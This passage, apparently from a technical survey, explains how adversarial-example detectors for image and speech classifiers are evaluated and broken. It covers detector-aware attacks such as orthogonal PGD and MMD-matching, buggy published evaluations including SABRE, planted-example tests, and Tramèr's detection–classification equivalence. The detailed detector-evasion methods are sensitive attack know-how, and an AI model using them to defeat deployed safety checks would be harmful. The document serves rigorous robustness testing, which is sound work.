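| Sum with λ = 0.5: (2, 1.5) | −0.75 | +0.25 |
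| Sum with λ = 1.5: (0, 2.5) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sum with λ = 3: (−3, 4) | +0.5 | −1.0 |

Both quantities fall only if λ is between 1 and 2. If the detector's gradient later doubles to (−4, 2), the range becomes 0.5 to 1, so λ = 1.5 makes L rise.

If λ is too high, the search can push g far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses its budget on a condition the image already meets. The tester may then credit the detector for the attack's failure.

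### Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent

Bryniarski and colleagues propose two versions of PGD that need no λ. The selective version follows ∇L until the classifier gives the target label, then follows ∇g, and switches back if the image loses that label. The method never works on a condition that the image already meets, but its steps can partly undo each other, as the first two rows of the table show.

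The orthogonal version switches in the same way but first removes the conflicting part of the gradient. While the classifier still gives the wrong answer from the attacker's point of view, the step uses

∇L − [(∇L · ∇g) / (∇g · ∇g)] · ∇g.

In the example, ∇L · ∇g = −5 and ∇g · ∇g = 4 + 1 = 5, so this is

(3, 1) − (−5/5) · (−2, 1) = (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2).

The dot product of (1, 2) and (−2, 1) is zero, so the step is at right angles to the detector's gradient. Moving the image by −0.1 × (1, 2) lowers L by about 0.5 and leaves g almost unchanged. Once the classifier gives the target label, the roles reverse:

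(−2, 1) − (−5/10) · (3, 1) = (−0.5, 1.5).

This step lowers g by about 0.25 and barely affects L. (The formula printed in the paper has the two gradients in the projection the wrong way round, but the text describes the calculation shown here.)

A two-pixel image has only one independent direction at right angles to a given gradient, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,071. The attack still can't move if the two gradients are exactly opposite, because nothing remains after the subtraction.

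### Four detectors that had seemed secure

Bryniarski and colleagues tried both attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- Honeypot builds hidden weaknesses into the classifier. Attacks tend to find these first, and the detector recognises the activations that they produce.
- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network on the activations of the classifier's fully connected layers.
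- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which receives a transformed version of the image.
- SPAM looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique borrowed from the search for messages hidden in images.

The first three tests used CIFAR-10, and the SPAM test used ImageNet. All the attacks were targeted at a randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives the joint success rate of whichever attack worked better, at two L∞ budgets and two false positive rates.

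| Detector | Success in the original tests | ε = 0.01, 5% FPR | ε = 0.01, 50% FPR | ε = 0.031, 5% FPR | ε = 0.031, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| DLA | at most 13% | 83% | 44% | 100% | 87% |
| SID | at most 9% | 93% | 77% | 100% | 98% |
| SPAM | 3% | 99% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

At the usual budget and a 5% false positive rate, none of the detectors stopped any attacks. Even at a threshold that rejects half of all clean images, Honeypot stopped only 8% of attacks and SID 2%. (The success rate against Honeypot at this threshold is above 99.9% in the paper's text, but 93% and 92% in its results table.) Honeypot's AUROC against plain FGSM was 0.994, so an oblivious test did not reveal this weakness.

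The better attack differed between detectors. Against DLA at the smaller budget and a 5% false positive rate, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal attack 37%. A tester who ran only the orthogonal attack would have concluded that DLA stops 63% of attacks instead of 17%. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly.

The tests of Honeypot, DLA and SID are strong because the team used the designers' own models. The designers of Honeypot and DLA also confirmed the results using the team's adversarial examples. The SPAM result is less direct. The published detector combined many simple classifiers in a way that gives no useful gradients, so the team trained a small neural network on the same pixel statistics and attacked that instead. The attack still shows that those statistics can't reliably separate clean from adversarial images.

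### An attack on the shared assumption

Bryniarski's attacks need the score of a particular detector. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) presented an attack that doesn't use the detector. Many detectors rely on adversarial images producing unusual activations inside the classifier, so the attack makes the activations look like those of clean images.

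They designed it mainly for detectors that examine a batch of images at once. These detectors often measure the difference between two sets of images with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 · (average similarity between A and B).

The similarity of two images is near 1 if their activations are close and near 0 if they are far apart. If A and B come from the same distribution, the three averages nearly cancel.

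Kaya and colleagues build 250 adversarial images together and minimise

γ · (sum of the MMDs over all layers) + (sum of the classifier losses for the target labels).

Each MMD compares the attacked images with clean images that the classifier gives the same labels. The budget is ε = 0.03 in L∞ distance.

An attack had to target every layer to evade detection at all of them. SAMMD, a batch detector by Gao and colleagues, examines only the last hidden layer. An attack on that layer alone reduced its detection rate to 1% for batches of 100, but similar tests on most earlier layers still flagged 80% to 100% of batches. An attack on the fifth layer lowered detection there to 3% but left it at 100% at the fourteenth. Evasion therefore doesn't always transfer to untargeted detectors, although Borji's detector-aware examples had evaded several feature-distance detectors that they didn't target. When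 the attack's objective included all layers, tests flagged no more than 3% of batches at any layer.

The weight γ controls the balance between the two aims. These results are for a CIFAR-10 classifier and batches of 300:

| γ | Images that fool the classifier | Batches that SAMMD flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

The tests are set to flag 5% of clean batches, so 6% is close to the false alarm rate. For comparison, SAMMD detects ordinary PGD examples every time when given only 30 of them. In the last row, 42% of the images no longer fool the classifier, so that row looks best only if one counts detections alone.

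The same images also degraded four detectors that examine one image at a time. The table gives the false positive rate at which each detector catches 95% of attacks. Flagging images at random would catch that many with a false positive rate of 95%.

| Detector | PGD | Kaya's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender (likelihood of the last hidden layer's activations) | 34% | 92% |
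| The Odds Are Odd (response to added noise) | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA (nearest neighbours at several layers) | 83% | 90% |

All four detectors end up near chance. The JTLA result adds little because that detector was already nearly useless against PGD in this test. The other three had some ability to detect PGD but lost most of it, even though the attack was not adapted to any of them.

Kaya and colleagues also found limits to the attack. With 2,000 adversarial images, half for tuning and half for testing, SAMMD flagged 78% of batches at a false alarm rate of 4%. The attack also weakened when the attacker had to build it on a different network. On a second ResNet-50, only 46% of the images fooled the classifier, and the most sensitive layer flagged 84% of batches of 100.

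### Layer inconsistency, tested by its designers

Everyone who ran the attacks above was testing someone else's detector. Designers now often run detector-aware tests themselves, but these tests have a poor record. According to Kaya and colleagues, the designers of three of the five published detectors they defeated had already tested them against detector-aware attacks and claimed the detectors were secure. A designer has less reason than an independent tester to keep improving an attack that fails. Independent testers have the opposite bias, because a failed attempt to break a detector is harder to publish than a successful one.

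Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, report unusually detailed tests of their own detector, RLT, which combines two scores. For the first, small networks reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer, and large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an adversarial example. For the second, the image is slightly transformed, and the score measures how much the classifier's output changes relative to the change in its internal activations.

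RLT has an AUROC of 0.9999 against the oblivious AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but the detector-aware results on the same classifier are much lower. The table gives the share of attacks stopped, which is 100% minus the joint success rate among images that the classifier originally labelled correctly.

| Attack | Budget (L∞) | 5% FPR | 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal PGD | 0.01 | 75.4% | 99.6% |
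| Orthogonal PGD | 8/255 | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.25 | 8/255 | 23.4% | 74.8% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | 8/255 | 22.6% | 73.0% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | 8/255 | 20.7% | 68.5% |

At the usual budget and a 5% false positive rate, about four attacks in five succeed. The weighted sum does better than orthogonal PGD, so the newer method isn't always stronger. The weighted sum also improves steadily as λ rises and does best at the highest value tested, so a larger λ might have made the attack more successful. At λ = 1, the standard deviation between runs was 8 percentage points, so an attacker who repeated the attack on each image and kept the best result would probably succeed more often. Yun and colleagues list restarts and stronger attacks as future work.

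They also measured how much the two aims conflict. On 1,000 successful PGD examples, the median cosine between the gradient for fooling the classifier and the gradient for lowering the reconstruction score was −0.762, compared with −0.71 in the two-pixel example. Removing the conflicting part of a gradient at the median angle leaves about 65% of its length, so the conflict slows an orthogonal attack but doesn't stop it.

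In the paper's comparison, the ranking of BEYOND and RLT depends on the perturbation budget, so reporting only one budget could have put either detector first. BEYOND uses a large separate network to compare an image with altered copies of itself. It stops 88.4% of orthogonal attacks at ε = 0.01 and a 5% false positive rate, which is better than RLT, but only 13.8% at ε = 8/255, which is worse.

The comparison also lists Honeypot, DLA, SID and SPAM. All 16 of their figures equal 100% minus the success rate of the orthogonal attack in the study by Bryniarski and colleagues, so Yun and colleagues appear to have copied them instead of running new tests. The table therefore lists DLA as stopping 62.6% of attacks at the smaller budget, although the selective attack had already reduced this to 17%. The SPAM figures come from ImageNet, but the table is labelled CIFAR-10.

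RLT did much better in two further tests, but they provide weaker evidence about the detector. Combined with a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, it stopped more than 93% of weighted-sum attacks at 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate. Such a classifier stops many attacks by itself, so only the improvement over the classifier alone can be attributed to RLT. RLT also stopped 97.6% of attacks by SimBA, which needs no gradients and changes the image by trial and error. But SimBA used only the classifier's output, so this was an oblivious test.

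### USAD, a batch detector tested by its designers

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones. The detector measures how widely the batch's activations are spread, and how each image's activations vary when it adds random noise to the image. It combines the two measurements and sets its threshold by repeatedly shuffling the clean and incoming images together, so that it flags about 5% of clean batches.

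For the detector-aware test, the designers changed PGD so that it also lowers the detector's test statistic. The perturbation budget was 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and every image in each batch was adversarial. The table gives the share of batches that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread only | Detector-aware | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
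| Noise response only | PGD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| Noise response only | Detector-aware | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | Detector-aware | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

Judged on PGD alone, the spread test is perfect and the noise test looks unnecessary. The detector-aware attack reverses their order.

USAD's 81.8% for batches of 10 is far above the result for either of its parts. Perhaps an attacker finds it much harder to lower both statistics together. But the combined statistic may be harder to optimise, in which case a better attack would lower USAD's result further. Running USAD on the images built against each part separately would help to tell these explanations apart.

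The table also counts only flagged batches. To calculate a joint success rate, a reader would need to know how many detector-aware images still fooled the classifier. Kaya's results for different values of γ show how much that number can vary.

The small perturbation budget is another reason for caution, since 4/255 is half the usual size. A larger budget tends to make oblivious attacks easier for USAD to detect, but it also gives a detector-aware attacker more perturbations to choose from. RLT's results at a 5% false positive rate fell from 75.4% to 33.7% when the budget rose from 0.01 to 8/255.

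An attacker can also weaken USAD without any optimisation by sending fewer adversarial images. Zhou and colleagues tested this with ordinary PGD and batches of 50 images. USAD flagged 90% of batches when 20 images were adversarial, but only 35% when 10 were.

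## Checking whether a failed attack means a strong detector

A flawed attack can make a detector look stronger than it is, as Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 with a detector based on dropout. The detector still caught 60% of the examples from their first attack designed to evade it, but after they replaced the attack's loss function, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

### The dropout detector

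Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons. The detector, by Feinman and colleagues, runs an image through the network L times with different neurons switched off, and measures how much the predictions vary:

U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) · Σ F_r(x)‖²,

where F_r(x) is the list of label probabilities from run r. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is 0. If half the runs are certain of one label and half are certain of another, U is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. The detector flags high values.

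Carlini and Wagner first reused the extra-label method from their attack on Gong's detector, with U(x) minus the threshold as the detector's score. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, not far below the 75% it caught on MNIST for examples made without accounting for it, so it seemed to hold up fairly well.

U depends on probabilities, which barely change with the raw scores when they are near 0 or 1. With two labels, if one label's raw score is z higher than the other's, its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of this curve is 0.25 at z = 0 but only 0.000045 at z = 10, about 5,500 times smaller. As a result, no single value of the attack's constant c suited the whole search.

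The second attack didn't use U at all. Carlini and Wagner fixed K random choices of which neurons to switch off, which gave them K ordinary networks, and added up the usual losses:

ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′).

If all K networks give an image the target label, a new random network probably will too, so U will be small. Each loss uses raw scores, which vary much less in scale.

The detector made attacks harder. The average L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rose to 1.1, which Carlini and Wagner describe as a fivefold increase. That is still about five brightness steps per value, a change they call imperceptible. Of the ten detectors they tested, they consider this the only one they didn't completely break. They explain that fooling many random networks is nearly as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen, and that fooling an unseen network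 on CIFAR-10 takes about four times the usual distance.

### Incomplete detector-aware tests

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all the designers had tried attacks aimed at their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen using only known techniques, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

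Some of the original attacks failed because of gradient masking, where the gradient doesn't usefully point towards nearby adversarial examples. Others used a loss that measured success poorly, so they could have failed even if they had found its best value. Five of the thirteen defences flag inputs, and their tests show both problems.

#### The Odds Are Odd

This detector flags an image if random noise changes the classifier's scores too much. Let m(x) be the lead of the predicted label over another label. For each other label, the detector computes

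m(x) − (average of m(x + δ) over many random noises δ)

and flags the image if any of these values is too high. The invented figures below show why standard attacks get caught.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Detector's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| PGD, averaged over noise | 40 | 32 | 8 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack stops as soon as the label changes, so a little noise easily changes it again. PGD keeps increasing the new label's lead over the others until it is abnormally large. The designers tried PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. This makes the image more resistant to noise but leaves the original lead too large. They claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at a budget of 8/255.

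Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attacked image imitate a clean one. They picked a clean image x_t from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

where z is the list of raw scores for all the labels. The lead is then about the same as for a clean image. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. When they averaged this new objective over noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, which is below the false positive rate. The designers had been right to average over noise but had combined it with the wrong objective.

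#### Turning a Weakness into a Strength

This detector applies two tests. It flags an image if noise changes the prediction too much, which catches images close to a boundary between labels. It also attacks the image and flags it if the attack takes too many steps, which catches images that the classifier labels with unusual confidence.

The designers' own attack added four loss terms, and only one had an adjustable weight. Two weren't differentiable, so they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real calculation but substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the term for fooling the classifier would dominate the other three.

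The published results also contained a warning sign. The designers ran PGD with two losses that usually give success rates within a few percentage points of each other, but at ε = 0.1 the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and more than 32% with the other.

The gap came from the designers' PGD code. Standard L∞ PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so small gradients still produce full steps. The designers' version used the gradient itself. For one of the losses, the gradient can be 10⁻⁵ or smaller when the classifier is confident, so the image barely moved. The detector's second test used the same code to count steps. The designers said they had meant to leave out the sign, but Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with it.

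The re-test avoided a combined loss altogether. Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence adversarial example x′ and searched the line between it and the original image x:

x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x.

If a point on the line was too far from the boundary, they moved towards x, and if it was too sensitive to noise, they moved back towards x′. They halved the interval each time and soon found a point that passed both tests. The update rule printed in the paper reverses these two directions. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections.

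Even this attack could have failed because of which values of α it tried. An earlier version tried 1,000 values and sometimes missed the right one because it was below 0.0001.

#### Three other detectors

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust?* introduced a classifier that computes a separate score for each label. It encodes the image as several random vectors, reconstructs the image and label from each, and combines four terms into the score. A detector then rejects images with unusual label probabilities. The designers attacked all the components together and couldn't reduce accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10, even with L∞ perturbations of up to 25/255.

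Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms differed much between labels. Attacking that term alone cut accuracy below 5%, and the detector caught only 10% of the CIFAR-10 examples, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. They then altered each image so that its internal features matched those of a clean image from another class, which fooled both the classifier and the detector every time on CIFAR-10.

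The temporal dependency detector for speech recognition transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks whether the result matches the start of the full transcription. The designers tried three attacks, and none succeeded every time, even when allowed to change the recording without limit. An unlimited attack can always succeed, so Tramèr and colleagues were confident that the test contained an error. They couldn't identify it because the designers hadn't released the attack code.

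Their own attack pushed the full recording towards a target phrase and the shortened recording towards the start of that phrase. Using the start of the current transcription instead would have made the two aims conflict, because that transcription keeps changing during the attack. The attack always succeeded, with a median L∞ distance of 46 on a scale with 65,536 values, compared with 41 without the detector.

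Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector for each label, trained to reject attacked images from other classes. After the classifier chooses a label, only that label's detector checks the image. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong labels. It could therefore use its budget to raise the cat detector's score while the classifier was labeling the image a truck, even though only the truck detector would check it.

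Tramèr and colleagues attacked one label at a time, raising only that label's classifier and detector scores, and kept the best of the nine results. This reduced robust accuracy (the share of attacked images that the defence handles correctly) from 30% to 11% at a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate. Increasing the steps from 100 to 200 and using 10 random starts lowered it by only one more point. This small drop and the detector's simplicity are reasonable evidence that 11% is close to the defence's true robustness at this budget.

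### Planting an adversarial example

Researchers discovered all these flaws by finding better attacks. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a test that can expose a weak attack without a better attack. The tester alters the classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checks whether the attack finds it.

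For each clean image, the tester does the following:

1. Make 999 randomly changed copies inside the perturbation budget, and one copy at its edge, with every value changed by the full ε.
2. Replace the classifier's last layer with a new one that has two labels.
3. Train the new layer to give the clean image and the inner copies one label and the edge copy the other. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
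4. Run the original attack on the new classifier.

The edge copy is now an adversarial example within the budget, so an attack that finds nothing is too weak. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and required the attack to succeed on at least 95% of them. They also searched for adversarial examples at random, with 400 tries per image. If random search succeeds often, the test is too easy, and passing it is only weak evidence that the attack is strong.

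#### The two versions for detectors

Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the edge copy must be one that the detector accepts, and the attack has to find an image that gets the other label and passes the detector. An attack that ignores the detector can still do well in this version, because the designers tuned the detector for a different classification task and it may flag hardly anything.

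The inverted version reverses the detector's output. The edge copy must be one that the detector flags, and the attack must find a flagged image that gets the other label. The attack must pass both versions.

An attack that ignores the detector will struggle to score well on both the regular test and the inverted one. Suppose the detector flags about the same share q of the attack's images in both tests. The attack then scores at most 1 − q on the regular test and at most q on the inverted one, so at least one score is 0.5 or lower.

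#### Which evaluations failed

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published evaluations, and eleven failed. These included all three evaluations of detectors: The Odds Are Odd, Honeypot and ML-LOO, which examines the classifier's internal activations.

Nobody had independently re-tested ML-LOO before Zimmermann and colleagues did. The attack used by ML-LOO's designers scored 0.26 on one version and 0.63 on the other. This fits the reasoning above, because the attack ignored the detector. Zimmermann's group then wrote a PGD attack that also matched the features of a clean image. It scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

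The test also exposed an error in the evaluation of a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, which isn't a detector. The original attack scored 0.04. Some of the network's normalisation settings had not been frozen, so the network kept changing during the attack. With the settings frozen and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0 and robust accuracy fell from about 60% to 1% or less.

#### Where the test is inconclusive

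Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack itself worked, but it was designed to move away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it could correct the classifier's mistakes on images it got wrong. The planted test can't reveal this flaw because its two-label classifier makes no mistakes on clean images. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

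Four of the later attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defences they targeted. One was Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on Honeypot. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a stronger attack may exist, but Bryniarski and colleagues had already reported 100% success at the same budget and false positive rate. The planted example may have been harder to find than the adversarial examples that already existed.

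A tester can make the test harder by moving the boundary between the two labels closer to the planted example. Zimmermann and colleagues tried this with three attacks that had reduced another defence's accuracy to 32.3%, 8.2% and 0.7%. As the boundary moved closer, the first two attacks found fewer planted examples, while the strongest still found all of them.

They recommend starting with the hardest setting and making the test easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. A tester who wants to pass can easily exploit this, since even a poor attack will pass an easy enough test. The safeguard is to report the success rate of random search at the same setting, because a pass means little if random search does nearly as well.

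### SABRE

SABRE is a preprocessing defence, not a detector, and filters an image before the classifier labels it. IEEE S&P, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted it in 2024. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) showed that errors in SABRE's code had hidden the defence's complete failure.

Reviewers could have seen several warning signs in the SABRE paper itself:

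- It reports about 93% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, so accuracy should be no better than guessing.
- On a set of speech commands, accuracy is 83.6% without an attack and 95.7% under 20-step PGD. The unaltered input is always within the budget, so accuracy under the best attack can't be higher than clean accuracy.
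- An attack with 100 PGD steps does less damage than the single step of FGSM.

On the first point, the designers replied that the reasoning is sound in theory but doesn't guarantee that any attack would find such perturbations. This is the concern with gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the attack misses them. On the second point, they said that SABRE filters more strongly when the input is noisier. This could explain why it does well on attacked inputs, but it also means the attack made the classifier's task easier.

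Carlini traced the original result to a BPDA wrapper, which replaced the preprocessing step's true gradient with a poor estimate. The designers acknowledged that removing the wrapper reduced accuracy to 0%. They then released three more versions of the code, and Carlini broke each with a small change.

| Version | Problem | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unnecessary BPDA wrapper | Remove it | 0% |
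| 2 | New rounding step with a gradient that points the wrong way | Add a BPDA wrapper | 0% |
| 3 | Rounding step with a gradient of zero | Skip rounding while building the attack | 0% |
| 4 | PGD raises accuracy to 100% | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

Carlini got the result for version 2 on a model he trained himself, because the designers hadn't yet provided one. The rounding function in that version was meant to have a useful gradient, but it returned a whole number minus a small multiple of the input. Its slope was therefore negative almost everywhere, so PGD moved away from adversarial examples.

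According to Carlini, the designers first told him that rounding was part of the original defence, and later that the original experiments hadn't used it. He also says they didn't check the adversarial examples he sent them for version 4. Their published reply covers only his criticism of the evaluation, so they have given no equivalent account of the code changes.

The designers had described SABRE as robust to adaptive attacks, but they were referring to AutoAttack. They said attacks designed specifically against SABRE were outside the paper's scope. A reviewer might have discovered this before publication by asking how the adaptive attack targeted SABRE.

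### Checks to run after an attack fails

A tester whose attack has failed can start with the easy checks and move on to those that need new code. Some of the best examples come from defences that don't flag inputs, but the same checks apply to detectors if the tester measures the joint success rate.

#### More steps

An attack should run until extra steps stop helping. The designers of one defence, which combines several varied classifiers, used 10 steps of ε/10 each. An image starting at the centre of the allowed region could only just reach the edge if every step went the same way. Tramèr and colleagues changed one thing after another, with ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10:

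| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 0% |

If accuracy is still falling at the last setting, the tester hasn't finished.

#### Larger budgets

The joint success rate should reach 100% once the budget is large enough. For a classifier without a detector, an L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to make every image the same grey square. A detector might correctly flag a grey square, so a detector test should go up to a budget of 1. At that budget, the attacker can replace the image with a clean photograph from another class that the classifier labels correctly and the detector accepts, so an attack that still fails is broken.

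A drop in accuracy as the perturbation budget grows is not enough to rule out gradient masking. A defence based on error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, and the drop was presented as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite, because accuracy should have fallen much further. They removed some numerically unstable operations, strengthened the attack, and reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 5%.

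#### Random noise

Random noise within the perturbation budget should succeed less often than a proper attack. If it produces adversarial examples that the attack missed, the gradients are probably misleading.

Testing with random noise can also reveal problems unrelated to gradients. When Tramèr and colleagues tried thousands of random perturbations on the generative classifier, its MNIST accuracy fell below 50%. The cause was the classifier's own randomness. It mislabelled even unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could send the same image repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake.

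#### Gradient-free attacks

Some attacks use only the outputs of the classifier and detector, so a zero or misleading gradient doesn't affect them directly. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence can still use these attacks, so that knowledge is no reason to leave them out of an evaluation.

A tester can also estimate a smoother gradient from many nearby points. The defence k-Winners Take All deliberately makes the classifier's output jump after tiny changes to the image. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradient estimates over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%. This requires two million perturbed copies per image, so a tester may have to use a small sample of images.

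Gradient-free attacks often do poorly against defences that use randomness, because the output changes from one query to the next. A failed gradient-free attack is therefore weak evidence that such a detector is strong, unless the attack averages over repeated queries.

#### Removing components

The last check is to remove parts of the defence, attack what remains, and try the resulting images on the full defence. This takes more work but can show which part is blocking the attack.

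Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* with a classifier that makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. The original attack code found only 60% of planted examples. Zhang and colleagues replaced the unusual rule for combining predictions with a plain average, then built their attack on that simpler version. The table gives the full defence's accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

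| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on the simpler version | 32.6% |
| With gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

Adversarial images built without the combining rule worked much better against the full defence than direct attacks did, so the rule was mostly masking the gradient. If the rule had made the defence robust, those images should have done badly.

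Successful attacks need checking too. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues made perturbations up to 10 times larger than the budget allowed, because each stage of the attack measured the perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error. The corrected attack saves its final images, and a separate program measures their distance from the originals and runs them through the unmodified defence.

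## Comparing a detection claim with what robust classifiers achieve

Most of the checks above require running the detector, but a reader who has only the paper can compare its claim with results on a better-understood problem, training classifiers to label attacked images correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands every attack within a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2, although the classifier may be far too slow to run.

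Apart from the computation required, a claim that a CIFAR-10 detector handles 90% of images at 8/255 is equivalent to a claim that a classifier has 90% accuracy under any attack at 4/255. Researchers would doubt the classifier claim, because the best result in 2021 was about 79%. The detector claim sounds more believable because most people consider detection easier.

### From a detector to a classifier

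Tramèr treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust at distance ε on an image x with true label y if

- it accepts x and labels it y;
- it either rejects or labels as y every image within ε of x.

Robust accuracy with detection is the share of images that meet both conditions. The condition on x rules out a system that rejects everything. A classifier that cannot reject images is robust on x only if it labels every image within the distance as y.

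The theorem says that if a system has robust accuracy with detection of A at ε, one can build a classifier from it with robust accuracy of at least A at ε/2. Its accuracy on clean images is also at least as high as the system's, counting rejected clean images as errors. Given an input x̂, the new classifier does the following:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for any that it accepts, and return that image's label.
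3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose the system is robust at ε on an image x, and an attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε/2 away.

- If the system accepts x̂, the label is y, because x̂ is within ε of x.
- If the system rejects x̂, the search always has something to find. The original image x is within ε/2 of x̂, and the system accepts it.
- The search may return some other accepted image x′ instead. But x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is at most ε/2 from x, so x′ is within ε of x and its label must also be y.

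The new classifier is therefore right about every such x̂.

A one-dimensional example shows why the distance halves. Let x be an image of a cat at position 0, and let ε = 8. The system accepts positions from −3 to 3 as cats and positions 9 and above as dogs, and rejects everything else. If the attacker moves the image to 4, the search covers 0 to 8 and can find only cats. If the attacker moves it to 6, the search covers 2 to 10 and might return a dog.

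Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect two flipped bits but correct only one, because turning 000 into 111 takes three flips.

### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, one can use a classifier with robust accuracy A at ε/2 to build a detector with robust accuracy of at least A at ε. The detector searches for an image within ε/2 of its input that the classifier labels differently from the input. If it finds one, it rejects the input, and otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

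Take an image x on which the classifier is robust at ε/2. The detector accepts x, because every image within ε/2 has the label y. Now let an attacker move x to x̂, up to ε away. The detector accepts x̂ only if the classifier gives every image within ε/2 of x̂ the same label. One of these images is the midpoint between x and x̂. It is also within ε/2 of x, so its label is y, and the label of x̂ must be y too. (Tramèr states the converse for any distance measure, but this step needs a midpoint. L2 and L∞ always provide one, while some other distances don't.)

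This construction can reject many clean images. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers under attack, the classifier with the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in April 2026 labelled 93.68% of clean images correctly, and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. The construction would turn this classifier into a detector with a robust accuracy of about 74% at 16/255. But the detector would also reject the 20% of clean images that the classifier labels correctly only when they are not attacked, a false positive rate far above the usual 5%.

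### Working through one claim

Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, but a reader can calculate a lower limit from more common figures:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean images).

The true figure may be higher, because an image can count towards more than one of these errors. The calculation needs rates at a particular threshold, so Tramèr left out detectors whose papers give only an AUROC.

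Tramèr calculates that the claimed results of the Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues imply a robust accuracy of at least 81% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 20/255. By his theorem, such a detector could be turned into a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at half that budget, 10/255. The best classifier he could find in 2021 had 59% robust accuracy at 10/255.

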